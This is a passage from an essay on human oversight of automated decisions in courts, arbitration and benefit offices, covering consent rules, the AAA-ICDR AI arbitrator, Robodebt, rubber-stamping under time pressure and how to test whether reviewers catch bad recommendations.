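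This gives consent a much larger role than Vos gave it in 2024, when he said a consent requirement would serve "no practical purpose" because companies would collect consent as routinely as they do for website cookies. The two positions are partly compatible, since he was speaking in 2024 about automated decisions in general and later about courts, where a judge could make sure the parties understood. But in April Vos predicted that acceptance would "rapidly become automatic" once people saw how much quicker and cheaper the machine was. If so, consent in court could become routine too, especially for people who need a quick decision.

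The rule also applies to judges but not to administrative decisions, which Vos considers different because people can challenge them in court. A benefit office could therefore use a program without asking the claimant, as long as she could appeal. Many people who received Robodebt letters had the right to appeal but paid instead.

Vos said in August that he found it hardest to draw the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions. Judges can also ask their legal research tools who should win. A judge who gets an answer in seconds might need days to check it, and if she has 1,000 recommended decisions to review, she will approve them for lack of time. In 2024 Vos had reported a similar warning from Marc Clément, a French administrative judge, about officials who sign off lists of decisions on pensions, benefits and immigration. If both men are right, a rule that bans only machine-made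 decisions will change who signs decisions more often than it changes the outcomes.

### An arbitrator with a human signature

The AI arbitrator run by the American Arbitration Association and its international division is a working example of an arrangement based on consent. It has been available since November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties who rely only on documents. Both parties must opt in, and the system was trained on earlier construction awards and expert-labelled examples (AAA-ICDR, 2025).

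The system first summarizes each side's case, and the parties check whether it has understood them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), this step answers the common complaint that the judge or arbitrator never grasped the evidence or the argument. The system then drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the reasoning, changes the result if necessary, and issues the award. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* describes this process as a supervised workflow in which the human remains responsible.

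The association carefully chose cases without witnesses, so nobody has to decide whether someone is telling the truth. The parties are usually businesses arguing about money, so the arrangement is weak evidence about decisions in which grief or fear matters. Vos's worry also applies here, since an arbitrator who reads a well-written draft may be inclined to sign it. Much could be learned if the association published how often its arbitrators change the result and had some of them decide the same disputes without seeing the draft.

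### When review can work

The failures and occasional successes suggest that an overseer needs time, contact with the person concerned, information the machine lacks, authority to depart from the rule, and her name on the decision. In the benefit office, each of these would affect what happens to the woman whose earnings report was eleven days late.

Officials need enough time to review each case. An official who has to approve 1,000 recommendations in a working day of seven and a half hours has 27 seconds for each, which is enough to read the recommendation but probably not the claimant's letter. A program could also give officials more time. If ten officials each have 30 hours a week for late reports and 1,000 reports arrive, they can spend 18 minutes on each. If the program grants the 700 clearest waivers itself and leaves every refusal to the officials, they have an hour for each of the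 remaining 300. The office would have to check a sample of the automatic waivers, but a mistaken waiver would lose it some money, while a mistaken refusal could make a claimant lose her home.

The official should also be able to speak to the claimant. Robodebt replaced an investigation with a letter, and people who were ill, confused or grieving were the least able to answer it. In one phone call, the official would learn that the claimant's brother had died, that she was looking after her mother, and that she has no savings. A call matters even more for the person who writes only about "sorting out Dad's flat". The office could also borrow an idea from the AI arbitrator and send the claimant a short summary of her situation to correct before anyone decides.

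A call like this also gives the official information the program lacks. If she reviews the same data as the program, as California's law permits, she can catch an error in the arithmetic but has little else to add. The successful minority of bail judges appear to have used extra information. Forming her own view before she sees the recommendation also helps. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) found that interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. Participants liked those interfaces least, so an office that chose its software by staff preference might well choose a kind that does less to reduce overreliance.

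None of this helps if the official has to reclaim the payment anyway. This claimant is better off than the Dutch parents because the rule allows a waiver for good reason. But an office can take that discretion away in practice by setting a target for money recovered or requiring a manager's approval for every exception. Officials need to know that a reasoned waiver will not count against them. They also need a check on their own sympathies, since the next claimant may have a stronger case but write a less moving letter. Written reasons and regular comparison of similar files would make favouritism easier to spot while leaving officials free to show mercy.

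The claimant should also know who made the decision and be able to ask that person why. Naming the official gives them a reason to read carefully and makes them answerable to the claimant. But it can also be unfair, because an official who signs 1,000 recommendations a day barely controls the system they are blamed for. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. The office should therefore also name whoever chose the program and wrote its instructions, because those decisions caused the harm in Australia.

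An office can test whether its review works by mixing old files with deliberately wrong recommendations into the officials' work. For example, one file might contain a recommendation to recover money from a man whose letter mentions his wife's funeral in the last line. If the officials approve it, the office has to find out whether they missed the line, lacked the time to follow it up, or thought they were not allowed to waive the debt.
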